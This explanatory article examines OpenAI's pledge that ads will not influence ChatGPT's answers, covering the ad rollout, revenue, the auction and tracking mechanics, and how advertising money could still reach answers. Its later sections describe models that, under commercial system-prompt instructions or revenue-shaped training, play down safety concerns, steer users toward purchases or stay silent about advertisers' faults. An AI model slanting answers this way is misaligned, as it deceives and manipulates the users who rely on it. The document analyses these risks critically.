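# OpenAI's pledge that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers

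## What did OpenAI promise, and why did it start selling ads?

ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American artificial intelligence company OpenAI, writes replies to users' questions and requests. More than 1.2 billion people use it each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, a post of 21 October 2026, and most of them pay nothing. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to some American users, and by late October ads were available in 89 countries. Before the first ad appeared, OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. It calls this promise answer independence.

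Users can see only part of what that promise covers. Someone who asks for a taco recipe can see whether a grocery ad appears below the reply and whether it is labeled, but not why the recipe named one brand of hot sauce instead of another.

### Who sees the ads

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it planned to show ads in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, a cheap subscription that reached the United States that same day at $8 a month. Willison (2026) points out in a blog post of the same title that Go started as a trial in India in August 2025, at ₹399 a month. The more expensive subscriptions, which are Plus and Pro for individuals and Business, Enterprise and Education for organisations, have no ads.

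Not every paid subscription removes ads from ChatGPT, since Go subscribers still see them. Free users can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The company has also promised to always keep a paid tier without ads, but it did not say which one. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that this leaves OpenAI free to bring ads to other paid tiers.

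The first test covered logged-in adults in the United States. OpenAI said it would not show ads in accounts where the user said they were under 18 or OpenAI predicted that they were, or near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. Some of these limits have since changed. For instance, Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'* reported that by May, American advertisers could also reach logged-out users.

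### The five principles of 16 January

Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, signed the January post, which lists five principles.

Under *mission alignment*, OpenAI says it pursues advertising only to support its mission of making artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) benefit all of humanity. This is a reason for having ads, but it places no limit on them.

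OpenAI's pledge of *answer independence* has three parts: "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", OpenAI optimizes answers for what is "most helpful to you", and ads are "always separate and clearly labeled". Anyone can test the claim about labels with a screenshot, but the claim about influence concerns how ChatGPT produces its answers, so an outsider needs access to OpenAI's systems or a careful experiment to test it.

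The word "influence" can also be read narrowly or widely. On the narrow reading, OpenAI promises only that the ad under a recipe plays no part in the writing of that recipe. A company could keep that promise and still break the wider one, which is that nothing about the advertising business, including what OpenAI learns about which conversations earn money, affects how it trains and instructs its models. The introduction to the January post favours the wide reading, because OpenAI writes there that usefulness drives ChatGPT's responses and advertising never does, but the principle itself mentions only ads.

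*Conversation privacy* means OpenAI keeps chats "private from advertisers" and never sells user data to them. OpenAI's own ad system still uses the current conversation to pick an ad.

Under *choice and control*, users can clear the data OpenAI uses for ads and turn off ad personalization, which bases the choice of ads partly on their past chats, stored memories and earlier reactions to ads. Under the same heading, OpenAI promises that users will always have a way to avoid ads.

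In the last principle, *long-term value*, OpenAI writes, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and says it puts user trust and user experience above revenue. It names no measure that would show whether a particular decision had put revenue first.

A mockup in the same post shows ChatGPT giving recipes for a Mexican dinner party, with a labelled item below them for a bottle of hot sauce from an invented shop, Harvest Groceries. The recipes are the reply itself, which OpenAI calls the organic answer, and the hot sauce is a sponsored placement. On the same day, Simo wrote on X that answer independence was the most important of the principles. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reproduces the X post.

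### The launch text of 9 February

When the test began, OpenAI's launch announcement repeated the five headings but changed some of the text under them. The section on answer independence kept its first two sentences word for word. The section on long-term value dropped the commitment about time spent and the ranking of trust above revenue, and instead described how ads can help people discover products while they compare options. These omissions do not amount to a withdrawal, because the announcement refers back to the January principles and describes the test as putting them into practice.

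The announcement closes with a list of what "will always remain true": ChatGPT's answers stay "independent and unbiased", conversations stay private, and people keep "meaningful control" over their experience. At launch, OpenAI therefore applied an explicit "always" to three of its five principles, but not to long-term value. By promising "unbiased" answers, it also went further than its January wording, because an answer free of any advertiser's influence can still be biased, for example by the mix of websites a model learned from.

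OpenAI has kept repeating its central pledge as the business has grown. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, it again stated that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers.

### Why a reluctant company turned to ads

At Harvard University in May 2024, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called ads a "last resort" for the company's business model. He also called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and said he disliked ads as "an aesthetic choice". *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, contrasts these remarks with the January announcement. It attributes the change to money, citing internal documents obtained by The Information, a technology news site, that projected OpenAI would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026.

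The finances make that explanation plausible. OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, and used computing power that cost an estimated $9 billion or more. Revenue and computing had both roughly tripled each year since 2023, so the company's largest expense had grown along with its revenue. The estimate covers all of OpenAI's computing, not just what free users use. But only about 5% of users were paying as of October 2025, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Said to Explore Advertising in ChatGPT as Monetization Pressures Mount*. The rest add to computing costs and, without ads, bring in little or no revenue directly.

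OpenAI also faced pressure from investors to earn money from the chatbot, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI explores ways to make money from ChatGPT with conversational ads* (2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described the decision as part of an effort to diversify revenue before a possible stock market listing. OpenAI itself gives access as its main reason. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) reported that chief financial officer Sarah Friar argued at Davos in January that the mission was to benefit humanity and not only the people "who can pay". The two explanations are compatible, since free access on this scale has to be funded.

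On 2 December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo and told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other work, which delayed projects including advertising, shopping agents and personalized reports. Meanwhile, users were posting screenshots of what looked like ads, including a shopping link to the retailer Target. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on 6 December that there were "no live tests for ads". According to TMTPost, the Target link belonged to a checkout feature that OpenAI had launched in September. OpenAI announced its ad test just over six weeks after the memo.

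### The plan that staff discussed in December 2025

On 24 December 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI employees were discussing several ad formats, including one that was close to the opposite of answer independence. According to the article, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads May Prioritize Sponsored Content In AI Responses* (2025), OpenAI's models could give sponsored information "preferential treatment" so that it would show up in responses. The Decoder's *OpenAI may embed sponsored content directly into ChatGPT responses* relays the example of a user who asks for mascara recommendations and gets an ad for the cosmetics chain Sephora.

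Other ideas separated ads further from answers. Some mockups put sponsored information in a sidebar, and Sun (2025) adds in TMTPost that these carried a notice that the results included sponsored content. Another version showed ads only after the user asked for more. A person planning a trip to Barcelona would first get an ordinary itinerary, and would see links to paid tours only after clicking on the Sagrada Família.

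OpenAI's response was general. A spokesperson confirmed to The Information that the company was exploring advertising in ChatGPT.

The report is evidence of discussions and doesn't indicate that OpenAI built a model that favours sponsors. Its account of the mockups comes from an unnamed person who had seen them, and SiliconANGLE described the whole effort as still in early planning. The format that launched in February, a separate box below the answer, resembles the more cautious ideas. But if the report is accurate, employees regarded paid priority inside answers as a workable product only three weeks before Simo ruled it out. The barrier to that product would then be a company policy, which OpenAI could change.

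### How large the business has become

The launch terms suited large brands. Advertisers paid $60 per thousand showings of an ad and had to commit at least $200,000, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. In March the advertising technology firm Criteo connected about 17,000 of its clients to the system. In May OpenAI opened Ads Manager, a self-service tool that let small businesses buy ads directly.

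OpenAI began expanding ads abroad in mid-April, starting with Canada, Australia and New Zealand, The Keyword reported. OpenAI justified the expansion by citing "no impact on consumer trust metrics", which measure how users feel and cannot show whether answers changed. By 11 August, ads had also reached the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. A week later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced ads in 31 European markets, and in September OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan* put the total above 60 countries.

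Friar gave the newest revenue figure at an industry event in early December. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that annualized ad revenue was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November). MediaPost's *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026) gives the number of advertisers at a point between OpenAI's own announcements.

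| Date in 2026 | Annualized run rate | Advertisers | Countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $100 million | several hundred | 1 | PPC Land; The Keyword |
| 31 August | $1 billion | tens of thousands | over 40 | OpenAI |
| 7 October | not given | 60,000 | not given | MediaPost |
| 21 October | not given | over 100,000 | 89 | OpenAI |
| Early December | $3 billion | not given | not given | EconoTimes |

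The October figure for advertisers includes everyone who has ever run a campaign, so the number active at any one time may be lower. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the number of countries as 83, while OpenAI gives 89, but the same briefing reports that 26 countries were added to an earlier 63, which makes 89.

A run rate scales the income of a short recent period up to twelve months, so a company that earns $83 million in one month has a run rate of about $1 billion even if it earned nothing before. A busy period inflates the figure, and EconoTimes cautions that the $3 billion run rate may reflect a holiday peak. Actual ad revenue for 2026 will be much smaller. It would be roughly $0.9 billion if income rose in straight lines between the published figures and the $3 billion pace lasted until 31 December. OpenAI was aiming for a higher pace in 2026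 than the $1 billion run rate it reached in August, which, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*, brought the company closer to its ad target for the year but did not yet meet it.

Even at the December pace, ads bring in about $2.50 a year for each weekly user, while a year of Go brings in $96 at the American price. OpenAI's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, so ads make up 6% or less of it. According to the same report, that total was almost unchanged over two months and fell short of the company's projections. Ad revenue grew quickly that autumn, which gives OpenAI more reason to rely on it while its other income is stalled.

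## How does a recipe request lead to a grocery ad?

Someone who researches recipes in ChatGPT may see ads for meal kits or grocery delivery. OpenAI gave this example in its launch announcement, and Battelle's *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) reproduces the passage. In late October 2026, OpenAI explained how its software makes such a match. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the stages, and OpenAI's help pages for advertisers add details about the auction and prices.

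Suppose a user of the free version asks for Mexican dinner recipes for six friends on Saturday. One part of ChatGPT starts writing the recipes while another looks for an ad to put below them.

### Finding candidate ads

OpenAI doesn't show ads to users on its more expensive subscriptions or to anyone it identifies as under 18. Its age prediction can be wrong, so a 16-year-old misclassified as an adult may still see the grocery ad.

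The topic has to qualify too. OpenAI allows ads only beside conversations it considers safe and suitable for both users and brands, according to *Ads in ChatGPT*, its introduction for advertisers. A request for dinner recipes for six should qualify, but a request for recipes for someone recovering from an eating disorder should not, at least under the launch rules on health topics.

The system then converts the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which it uses to search a stock of ads. The queries for this request might be "Mexican meal kit" or "grocery delivery Saturday". Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if they share no words.

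In a toy version with two numbers, the first measures how much a text concerns food and the second how much it concerns travel. The recipe request might be (0.9, 0.2), an ad for a meal kit (0.8, 0.1) and an ad for flights to Mexico City (0.2, 0.9). The score for two texts is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. Against the request, the meal kit ad scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and the flight ad scores only 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36, even though it mentions Mexico. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which a model learns from large amounts of text.

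Comparing the request with every ad would be slow, since more than 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns. OpenAI therefore uses approximate-neighbor indexes, which organise the ads in advance so that a search examines only the most promising ones. This search sometimes misses the closest match.

Southern reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (2026) that advertisers cannot see the queries OpenAI's system writes, and that OpenAI has no plans to give them prompt-level reports. This protects the user, because the grocer never learns what the user typed. But the grocer also cannot check whether its ad ran under a taco recipe or something only loosely related, so it has to trust OpenAI's matching.

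Advertisers can describe their product in advance by writing context hints, which name the conversations, topics or keywords where it may be relevant. A meal-kit company might enter "planning a dinner party" or "quick Mexican food". These hints guide the matching, but OpenAI warns that they are not exact-match keywords and do not guarantee that an ad will run in a particular conversation. The system also reads the ad's title, its copy and the web page it links to, so OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* advises advertisers to explain what they offer, who it is for and when it may help.

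An ad for grocery delivery is close in meaning to a recipe request, but it would be of little use if the user had said a few messages earlier that the shopping was already done. OpenAI uses a language model, with extra training for the task, to interpret the chat and nominate candidate ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, calls this model a custom "orchestrator" that interprets what the user wants across several turns of conversation.

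The candidates then go through further checks. Some assess an ad's eligibility, its relevance and how users are likely to respond to it. Others enforce the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, remove duplicates and manage budgets, so a well-matched ad can be dropped for reasons unrelated to the user. Budget management includes pacing, which spreads a campaign's spending over time so that a small company doesn't use up its daily budget early in the day. Some advertisers can also set "Negative Phrases" to keep their ads away from subjects that their own brand policies rule out.

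### The auction

An auction decides which of the remaining ads appears and what it costs. EconoTimes attributes this decision to an auction tool rather than the language model, while Osmundson says the orchestrator runs the auctions. Both would be accurate if the model starts the auction and a separate program calculates the result.

OpenAI calls its method a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In an ordinary second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The weighted version first multiplies each bid by a number for the ad's relevance:

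score = bid × relevance

The ad with the highest score wins. Its advertiser pays the lowest bid that would still have matched the runner-up:

price = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

OpenAI has not published its formula or any relevance scores, so this is a textbook example with invented numbers. A grocer and a meal-kit company both want their ads to appear below the Mexican recipes.

| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Score | Result |
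|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocer A | $5.00 | 0.4 | 2.0 | Loses |
| Meal-kit firm B | $3.00 | 0.8 | 2.4 | Wins and pays $2.50 |

B wins although A bid more. B pays $2.50 (2.0 ÷ 0.8), the bid that would have matched A's score of 2.0. If relevance did not count, A would win and pay $3.00.

This design gives advertisers a reason to bid what a click is worth to them. Suppose a click is worth $3.00 to B. Raising the bid to $4.00 would not change the price, which depends on A's score. If B bid less than $2.50, it would lose a click worth more than its price.

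The weighting favors ads that fit the conversation, but it can also raise OpenAI's income. Advertising platforms commonly base such weights on how likely people are to click. If A's ad would get 4 clicks per thousand showings and B's would get 8, then at their full bids those showings would be worth $20 for A's ad and $24 for B's. B's ad would rank first and also have the higher expected income, so relevance weighting alone doesn't show that OpenAI gives up money for the sake of users.

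An ad with a large enough bid can also beat a more relevant one. If A raised its bid to $7.00, its score would be 2.8, and it would win and pay 2.4 ÷ 0.4 = $6.00 per click. In February OpenAI told users that if several advertisers were competing, it would first show the one "most relevant to your chat". Under that rule B would still win. The auction OpenAI now describes to advertisers also takes money into account and is meant to maximize "both advertiser and user value". OpenAI does not disclose how it balances the two.

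Some bids now arrive through other companies. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals with Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that advertisers were using advertising software from Magnite and PubMatic to set budgets, place bids and upload ads for ChatGPT. According to three people familiar with the deals, the aim is to fill unused ad space, and OpenAI's own ads system stays in control.

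### What appears, and what the advertiser pays for

The system does a final check before showing the winning ad and can suppress an ad that it classifies as inappropriate or that arrives too late to display. In that case, the user gets the recipes with no ad.

If B's ad passes, it appears below the recipes with the company's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link. B may not write all of this text. According to EconoTimes, a separate model from the one that writes ChatGPT's replies writes a neutral introduction for each placement. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reported that OpenAI can also change headlines, resize images, translate text and adjust the link to make an ad more relevant.

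The introduction is part of the sponsored placement, so it does not in itself break the promise of answer independence. But OpenAI's models can write both the recipe and some of the text accompanying the ad below it. Readers have to rely on the label and layout to tell paid text from unpaid text, because the writing style may not help.

What B owes OpenAI depends on how it set up its campaign. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced bidding by the click on 5 May, and advertisers can now choose among three goals:

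| Goal | What OpenAI tries to deliver | What the advertiser usually pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Showings of the ad | Each thousand showings |
| Clicks | Visits to the advertiser's site | Each valid click |
| Conversions | Purchases, sign-ups or other chosen actions | Each valid click |

A conversion is an action the advertiser wants after the click, such as an order for a first box of meals. In the usual conversion campaign, the system looks for users who are likely to order, but B pays for each click, whether or not the user orders. Some advertisers can use other billing options for these campaigns.

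For campaigns aimed at clicks, OpenAI recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5. To match the launch price of $60 per thousand showings at $3 to $5 per click, OpenAI would need 12 to 20 clicks per thousand showings, or 1.2% to 2%. When advertisers pay by the click, OpenAI earns nothing from an ad nobody clicks, so it gains more from predicting what a user will do next.

### Ad personalization and its controls

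The steps so far need only the current conversation. Choosing ads by that conversation's topic and intent is called contextual targeting. Ad personalization adds information from elsewhere in ChatGPT. If the user had told ChatGPT months ago that they were vegetarian, a personalized system could show an ad for a vegetable box instead of one for a delivery of beef for tacos.

OpenAI wrote in its August post that its ads system may use context from a person's broader ChatGPT experience "depending on the country and a user's settings".

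According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, users at launch could clear their ad history as well as turn off personalization and reset their ad data. With personalization off, the system doesn't use the old remark about being vegetarian, but a request for Mexican recipes can still bring up a grocery ad because the request alone is enough to choose one.

None of these choices gives advertisers access to the chats. According to OpenAI's February text, advertisers receive only aggregate figures, such as the number of views or clicks. Battelle, who has written about technology and media for decades, summed up the arrangement as "we will lease it in aggregate and target you personally". This is harsh but largely fits personalized ads. The meal-kit firm never receives people's data, but it pays to reach people whom OpenAI has selected using that data.

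### What happens after the click

Advertisers who pay for clicks want to know which clicks lead to sales. OpenAI offers two tools for this, the Pixel and the Conversions API. In advertising, a pixel is a small piece of code on the advertiser's website that reports a visitor's actions from their browser. A conversions API reports the same actions from the advertiser's servers, so it can work when a browser blocks the pixel.

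In *Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system*, a researcher who publishes as Buchodi examined this tracking from the outside by recording the data that passed between ChatGPT and phones whose owners had agreed to take part. Each ad carried four encrypted tokens, which are strings of characters that identify a click but that outsiders can't read. On merchants' websites, a tracking program called OAIQ sent OpenAI a record of the products people viewed. The tokens link that record to the ad in ChatGPT.

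For the recipe request, the sequence would go roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT displays the meal-kit ad with its encrypted tokens.
2. The user taps the ad, and a token travels with them to the company's website.
3. OpenAI's code on that site reports that the visitor looked at a box of taco ingredients, and later that they ordered it.
4. OpenAI matches the report to the click and adds one conversion to the advertiser's totals.

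The captured ads also contained an instruction to open links inside the ChatGPT app instead of a separate browser. This would let OpenAI observe where people go after a click, but the setting doesn't prove that it does.

The meal-kit firm sees its totals in Ads Manager, including views, clicks, spending, average prices and conversions. Much of the more detailed information goes from the firm to OpenAI. The promise to keep conversations private from advertisers does not restrict this data, which OpenAI can use to see which ads, and potentially which kinds of conversation, lead to sales.

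OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), published on 5 October, announced more tools for this measurement and more partnerships for attribution, which means working out which ad deserves credit for a sale. Later that month, the advertising company StackAdapt began letting its clients show more ads, on internet-connected televisions and websites, to people who had seen an ad in ChatGPT. Rijo (2026) points out in *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display* that StackAdapt does not explain how or where it matches a view to a person.

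That gap matters because OpenAI says advertisers get only aggregate data, and a total number of views is not enough to find an individual viewer. A click is easier to explain than a view without one, since it brings the person to the advertiser's own website. In the captured traffic, OpenAI's servers supplied the ad images, so the phone did not have to contact the merchant to display an ad. An intermediary may do the matching without showing names to the advertiser, but this is not clear from the public descriptions.

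### How OpenAI separates ads from answers

OpenAI runs its advertising services, models and code separately from the system that writes replies, according to EconoTimes. One benefit is that the user still gets the recipes on time if the ad system is slow or stops working.

The separation bears more directly on the promise if it also keeps information about ads from the model that writes the answer. Asad Awan, an advertising executive at OpenAI, said on the company's podcast in February 2026 that OpenAI does not tell that model which ad will appear. Without that information, the model could still mention a meal kit, but it could not adjust the recipe to suit the company whose ad the user is about to see.

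This separation would protect strongly against the simplest kind of influence, in which the ad under a recipe affects the recipe. The evidence for it is OpenAI's own account of its system. That account supports only the narrow reading of the promise, because using separate software for ads does not determine how OpenAI trains and instructs the answering model.

Information can still pass from ChatGPT's answers to the ad system despite the separation. The ad system has to read the conversation to choose relevant ads, and the conversation includes ChatGPT's earlier replies. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a brand of hot sauce, the user asks a follow-up question and an ad for the same brand appears. The brand may have paid for the recommendation, but the ad system could also have picked up the name from the first reply. With personalization on, both systems may also draw on the same memory, so a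 vegetarian user might get a vegetarian recipe and an ad for vegetables. A match between an ad and an answer is therefore weak evidence that the ad influenced the answer.

Buchodi's capture gives outsiders a partial view of the separation between ads and answers. ChatGPT sends its replies to the phone in small pieces over a connection that stays open, which is why the text appears gradually. The ads came through the same connection, between pieces of text. But each ad was a separate block of data with its own fields for the advertiser's name, headline, image and link, which the app could use to draw a distinct box.

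This fits OpenAI's description, because two separate systems can send data over one connection. It also shows that ChatGPT can send an ad before the reply is complete. The system must have chosen such an ad without the finished recipe, so the order of events does not rule out that the ad influenced the later part of the reply.

The capture could not show the search queries, losing bids, relevance scores or instructions OpenAI gave the answering model, because these stay on OpenAI's servers. A phone could receive the same blocks of data whether or not the answering model had seen the ad.

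## How could advertising money still reach an answer?

Even if the model writes a recipe without any information about the ad that will appear below it, OpenAI runs both the model and the ads, and it earns more when conversations lead to ad clicks. Ethicists call this a conflict of interest, which can exist even when everyone at a company behaves honestly.

### Conflict without misconduct

The best-known definition of a conflict of interest comes from *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. He defines it as a set of conditions in which a professional's judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one, such as income. *The juggling act of pharmacists in Sweden* applies this definition to pharmacists, who give health advice while working in retail. A pharmacist who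 recommends a cough syrup has a conflict of interest if the shop they work for profits from the sale, even if the recommendation is right.

In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a committee on American medicine built on Thompson's work and defined a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence, whether or not anyone gives in to it. The committee considered most secondary interests, including financial ones, legitimate as long as they don't outweigh the primary interest in a decision. It said that money can influence people without their noticing, and that even small gifts may do so.

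According to *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, an interest creates a conflict only when others rely on the decision-maker's judgement and one of the competing interests has a claim to priority. ChatGPT meets both conditions, because users rely on its answers and OpenAI says it puts their trust and experience above revenue. The conflict is OpenAI's, since a model has no income to protect, but it could still affect answers because OpenAI decides how to train the model, what instructions to give it and which tools to connect to it.

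Rodwin objects to this definition in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* because "conflict of interest" already had a clear meaning in law and public policy. Legal rules on conflicts mostly concern people with a duty of loyalty, such as trustees and lawyers, and it is unclear whether a chatbot company owes its users one. OpenAI's promise therefore supports the ethical claim better than the legal one.

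People accused of a conflict of interest often reply that they would never let money affect their decisions. Harsha reports in *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest* that Thompson and the political scientist Archon Fung call this the "honesty claim" and consider it a mistake. Outsiders usually cannot check motives, and people can deceive themselves about their own. Others commonly ask critics to judge their decisions instead, but the National Academies respond that many decisions are close calls with plausible reasons for several choices, so a decision may not reveal what influenced it.

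The committee also says that the severity of a conflict depends on the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, the decision-maker's discretion, the possible harm, and how far anyone can hold the decision-maker to account. Ads still bring in a small part of OpenAI's revenue, and a slightly slanted recipe does little harm. But the ad business is growing quickly, the same model answers a vast number of people, and a recipe request leaves the model a lot of discretion.

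### Two helpful answers to one request

A user might ask ChatGPT for Mexican dinner recipes for six friends on Saturday. One answer could include a question about whether the user has rice, canned beans and onions, a recipe for bean tacos based on those ingredients, and a list of four things to buy.

Another answer suggests the same tacos but starts by saying that dinner for six takes a lot of shopping and measuring. It mentions that a meal kit supplies everything in the right amounts and ends by offering to compare kits that arrive by Saturday.

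A reasonable person could call either answer helpful. The first is cheaper and uses up food, while the second would suit someone who works late all week. Neither contains a false statement or names a brand. If the user had asked for recipes "with what I have at home", the second answer would clearly be worse, so commercial interests can influence an answer most when the request is vague.

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, call this category steering, in which the answer promotes a type of product and the leading seller benefits without being named. Their example is advice to buy a good treadmill, paid for by a dominant treadmill maker. They also describe problem amplification, as when a supplement industry pays for answers that blame tiredness on missing vitamins instead of habits. The remark about shopping and measuring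 is a mild version of this.

They define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(product chosen, with the intervention) − P(product chosen, without it)

The intervention is any change that serves a commercial interest, such as a new instruction to the model. As an invented example, suppose ChatGPT would normally mention meal kits in 5% of answers to this request, and a change made for money raises this to 15%. Suppose also that 10% of users who read about kits order from one particular firm, compared with 1% of other users.

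- Without the change: 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0145
- With the change: 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.0235

The firm's orders rise from 14.5 to 23.5 per thousand conversations, although no answer names it. A user who gets the meal-kit answer cannot tell whether money produced it, because some users would have got that answer anyway. The influence could be detected only by comparing many answers with a baseline free of commercial pressure.

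That baseline is hard to establish because models answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next and are trained on a web already full of marketing. Qiu and Mei consider the distinction between commercial framing and a model's ordinary biases inherently ambiguous.

### Seven routes from money to answers

Qiu and Mei argue that commercial influence is trustworthy only if outsiders can establish that it occurred and estimate how the answer would have read without it, and if users can discount or reverse it. A labelled ad below a recipe meets these conditions fairly well, since the user can see it and hide it, but most other ways money could have an influence meet them less well.

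In the table, the narrow reading of the pledge covers only the ad under an answer, and the wide reading also covers how OpenAI trains and instructs its models.

| Route | Does the pledge cover it? | Would separate systems block it? | What trace would it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad text or sponsor instructions in the model's context | Yes | Ad text, yes; instructions from OpenAI, no | Prompts stored on OpenAI's servers |
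| Training that rewards answers which earn more | On the wide reading | No | Internal records; changes between model versions |
| Paid choice of sources, shops or products | Yes for ads; unclear for sales commissions | Only if search and ads share no ranking data | Visible links, hidden rankings |
| Answers or follow-up questions that drift toward buying | On the wide reading | No | A pattern across many answers |
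| Silence about an advertiser's faults | Yes, if advertising causes it | Partly | Almost none in a single answer |
| An ad that borrows authority from an honest answer | No | No | A visible ad; its effect shows only in studies of users |
| A user's question to ChatGPT about an ad | Yes | No, because the user shares the ad | The ad and the reply, both in the chat |

### Instructions and training

The simplest way to favour a sponsor would be to put the sponsor's text or wishes in the model's context, which is the text it receives before it writes a reply. OpenAI rules this out in its help pages, where it writes that advertisers have "no ability to shape, rank, or alter" ChatGPT's responses.

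Separate software can keep an ad's text out of the context, but OpenAI could still add commercial instructions to the system prompt, which an operator gives a model before the user's conversation begins. *The Missing Red Line* (2026) found that commercial instructions led models to play down safety concerns.

OpenAI's models are supposed to rank instructions by their source, but this offers limited protection. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, places system messages above developers' and users' instructions. Objectivity is a user-level default, so a system message can override it. The main safeguard is therefore OpenAI's restraint. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. This commitment is more specific than the advertising pledge because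 it names the mechanism. OpenAI has also committed to further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour, for example through system messages.

Training could have the same effect without any instruction. Developers score a model's trial answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If ad income counted toward the score, answers that mention meal kits would become more common. This change would happen long before the user asked about tacos, so hiding Saturday's ad from the model would not undo it.

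OpenAI says in the same post that it intends to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue. This is the most important commitment on the wide reading of the pledge, but it is a statement of intention, and revenue could affect a model even if no one trains it to earn more. Suppose users rate two versions of ChatGPT equally, but one earns 5% more because its answers mention more things to buy. If a manager releases that version because it earns more, revenue will have influenced the answers users get.

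Such a gap is plausible because the ad system reads ChatGPT's replies to match them with ads. A reply that mentions meal kits gives the system more to match than a reply about using up rice. OpenAI can therefore earn more from one style of answer even if no information flows from the ads to the model. It could also earn more from longer conversations, which offer more places for ads.

A user would see no sign of this in a chat. OpenAI's records might show which measures decided a release, but outsiders would see only that a new version behaves differently. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights similarly says that labels don't help users find out whether training has tilted the answer itself. OpenAI also acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that departs from the Model Spec, so even proof of a tilt would not show that OpenAI intended it.

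### Sources, next steps and omissions

When ChatGPT looks something up, a search program selects web pages and the model writes its answer from them. If payments affected the selection, the model could summarize its sources faithfully and still give a slanted answer. Qiu and Mei point out that the answer would look unsponsored, and that an auditor would need access to the rankings, which companies rarely give.

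The problem grows when an assistant acts for the user. A search engine that favours one travel site may still list its rivals lower down, but an assistant that books through Expedia instead of Booking.com removes the other site from the user's choices. A user who asks ChatGPT to order the taco ingredients may never learn which grocers it passed over. If the chosen grocer had paid for its selection as an advertiser, OpenAI would have broken its pledge. A commission on each order is harder to classify, because the pledge is about ads and a grocer can pay a commission without advertising.

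However, ChatGPT may favour a shop in an answer even if OpenAI took no money for it. Qiu and Mei distinguish paid advertising from two other causes of such favouritism, a platform's preference for its own products and manipulation by outsiders. They cite an experiment in which altered web content made a product 2.5 times as likely to appear among Bing's camera recommendations. A seller who alters web content in this way pays the chatbot's operator nothing.

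Advertising money can also influence what the assistant offers to do next. After the recipes, ChatGPT might offer to write a shopping list or to find kits that arrive by Saturday. Either offer is harmless on its own, but over many conversations they send people to different sellers. Perplexity, a rival AI search company, once sold sponsored follow-up questions but has reportedly phased them out.

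Over months, repeated suggestions of this kind might change what a person considers a normal way to cook. Qiu and Mei call this preference shaping and rank it as the hardest form of influence to detect, because no single answer contains it. They concede there is little direct evidence of it in commercial products. Some of the evidence they do cite is that biased models and writing assistants have shifted people's political opinions.

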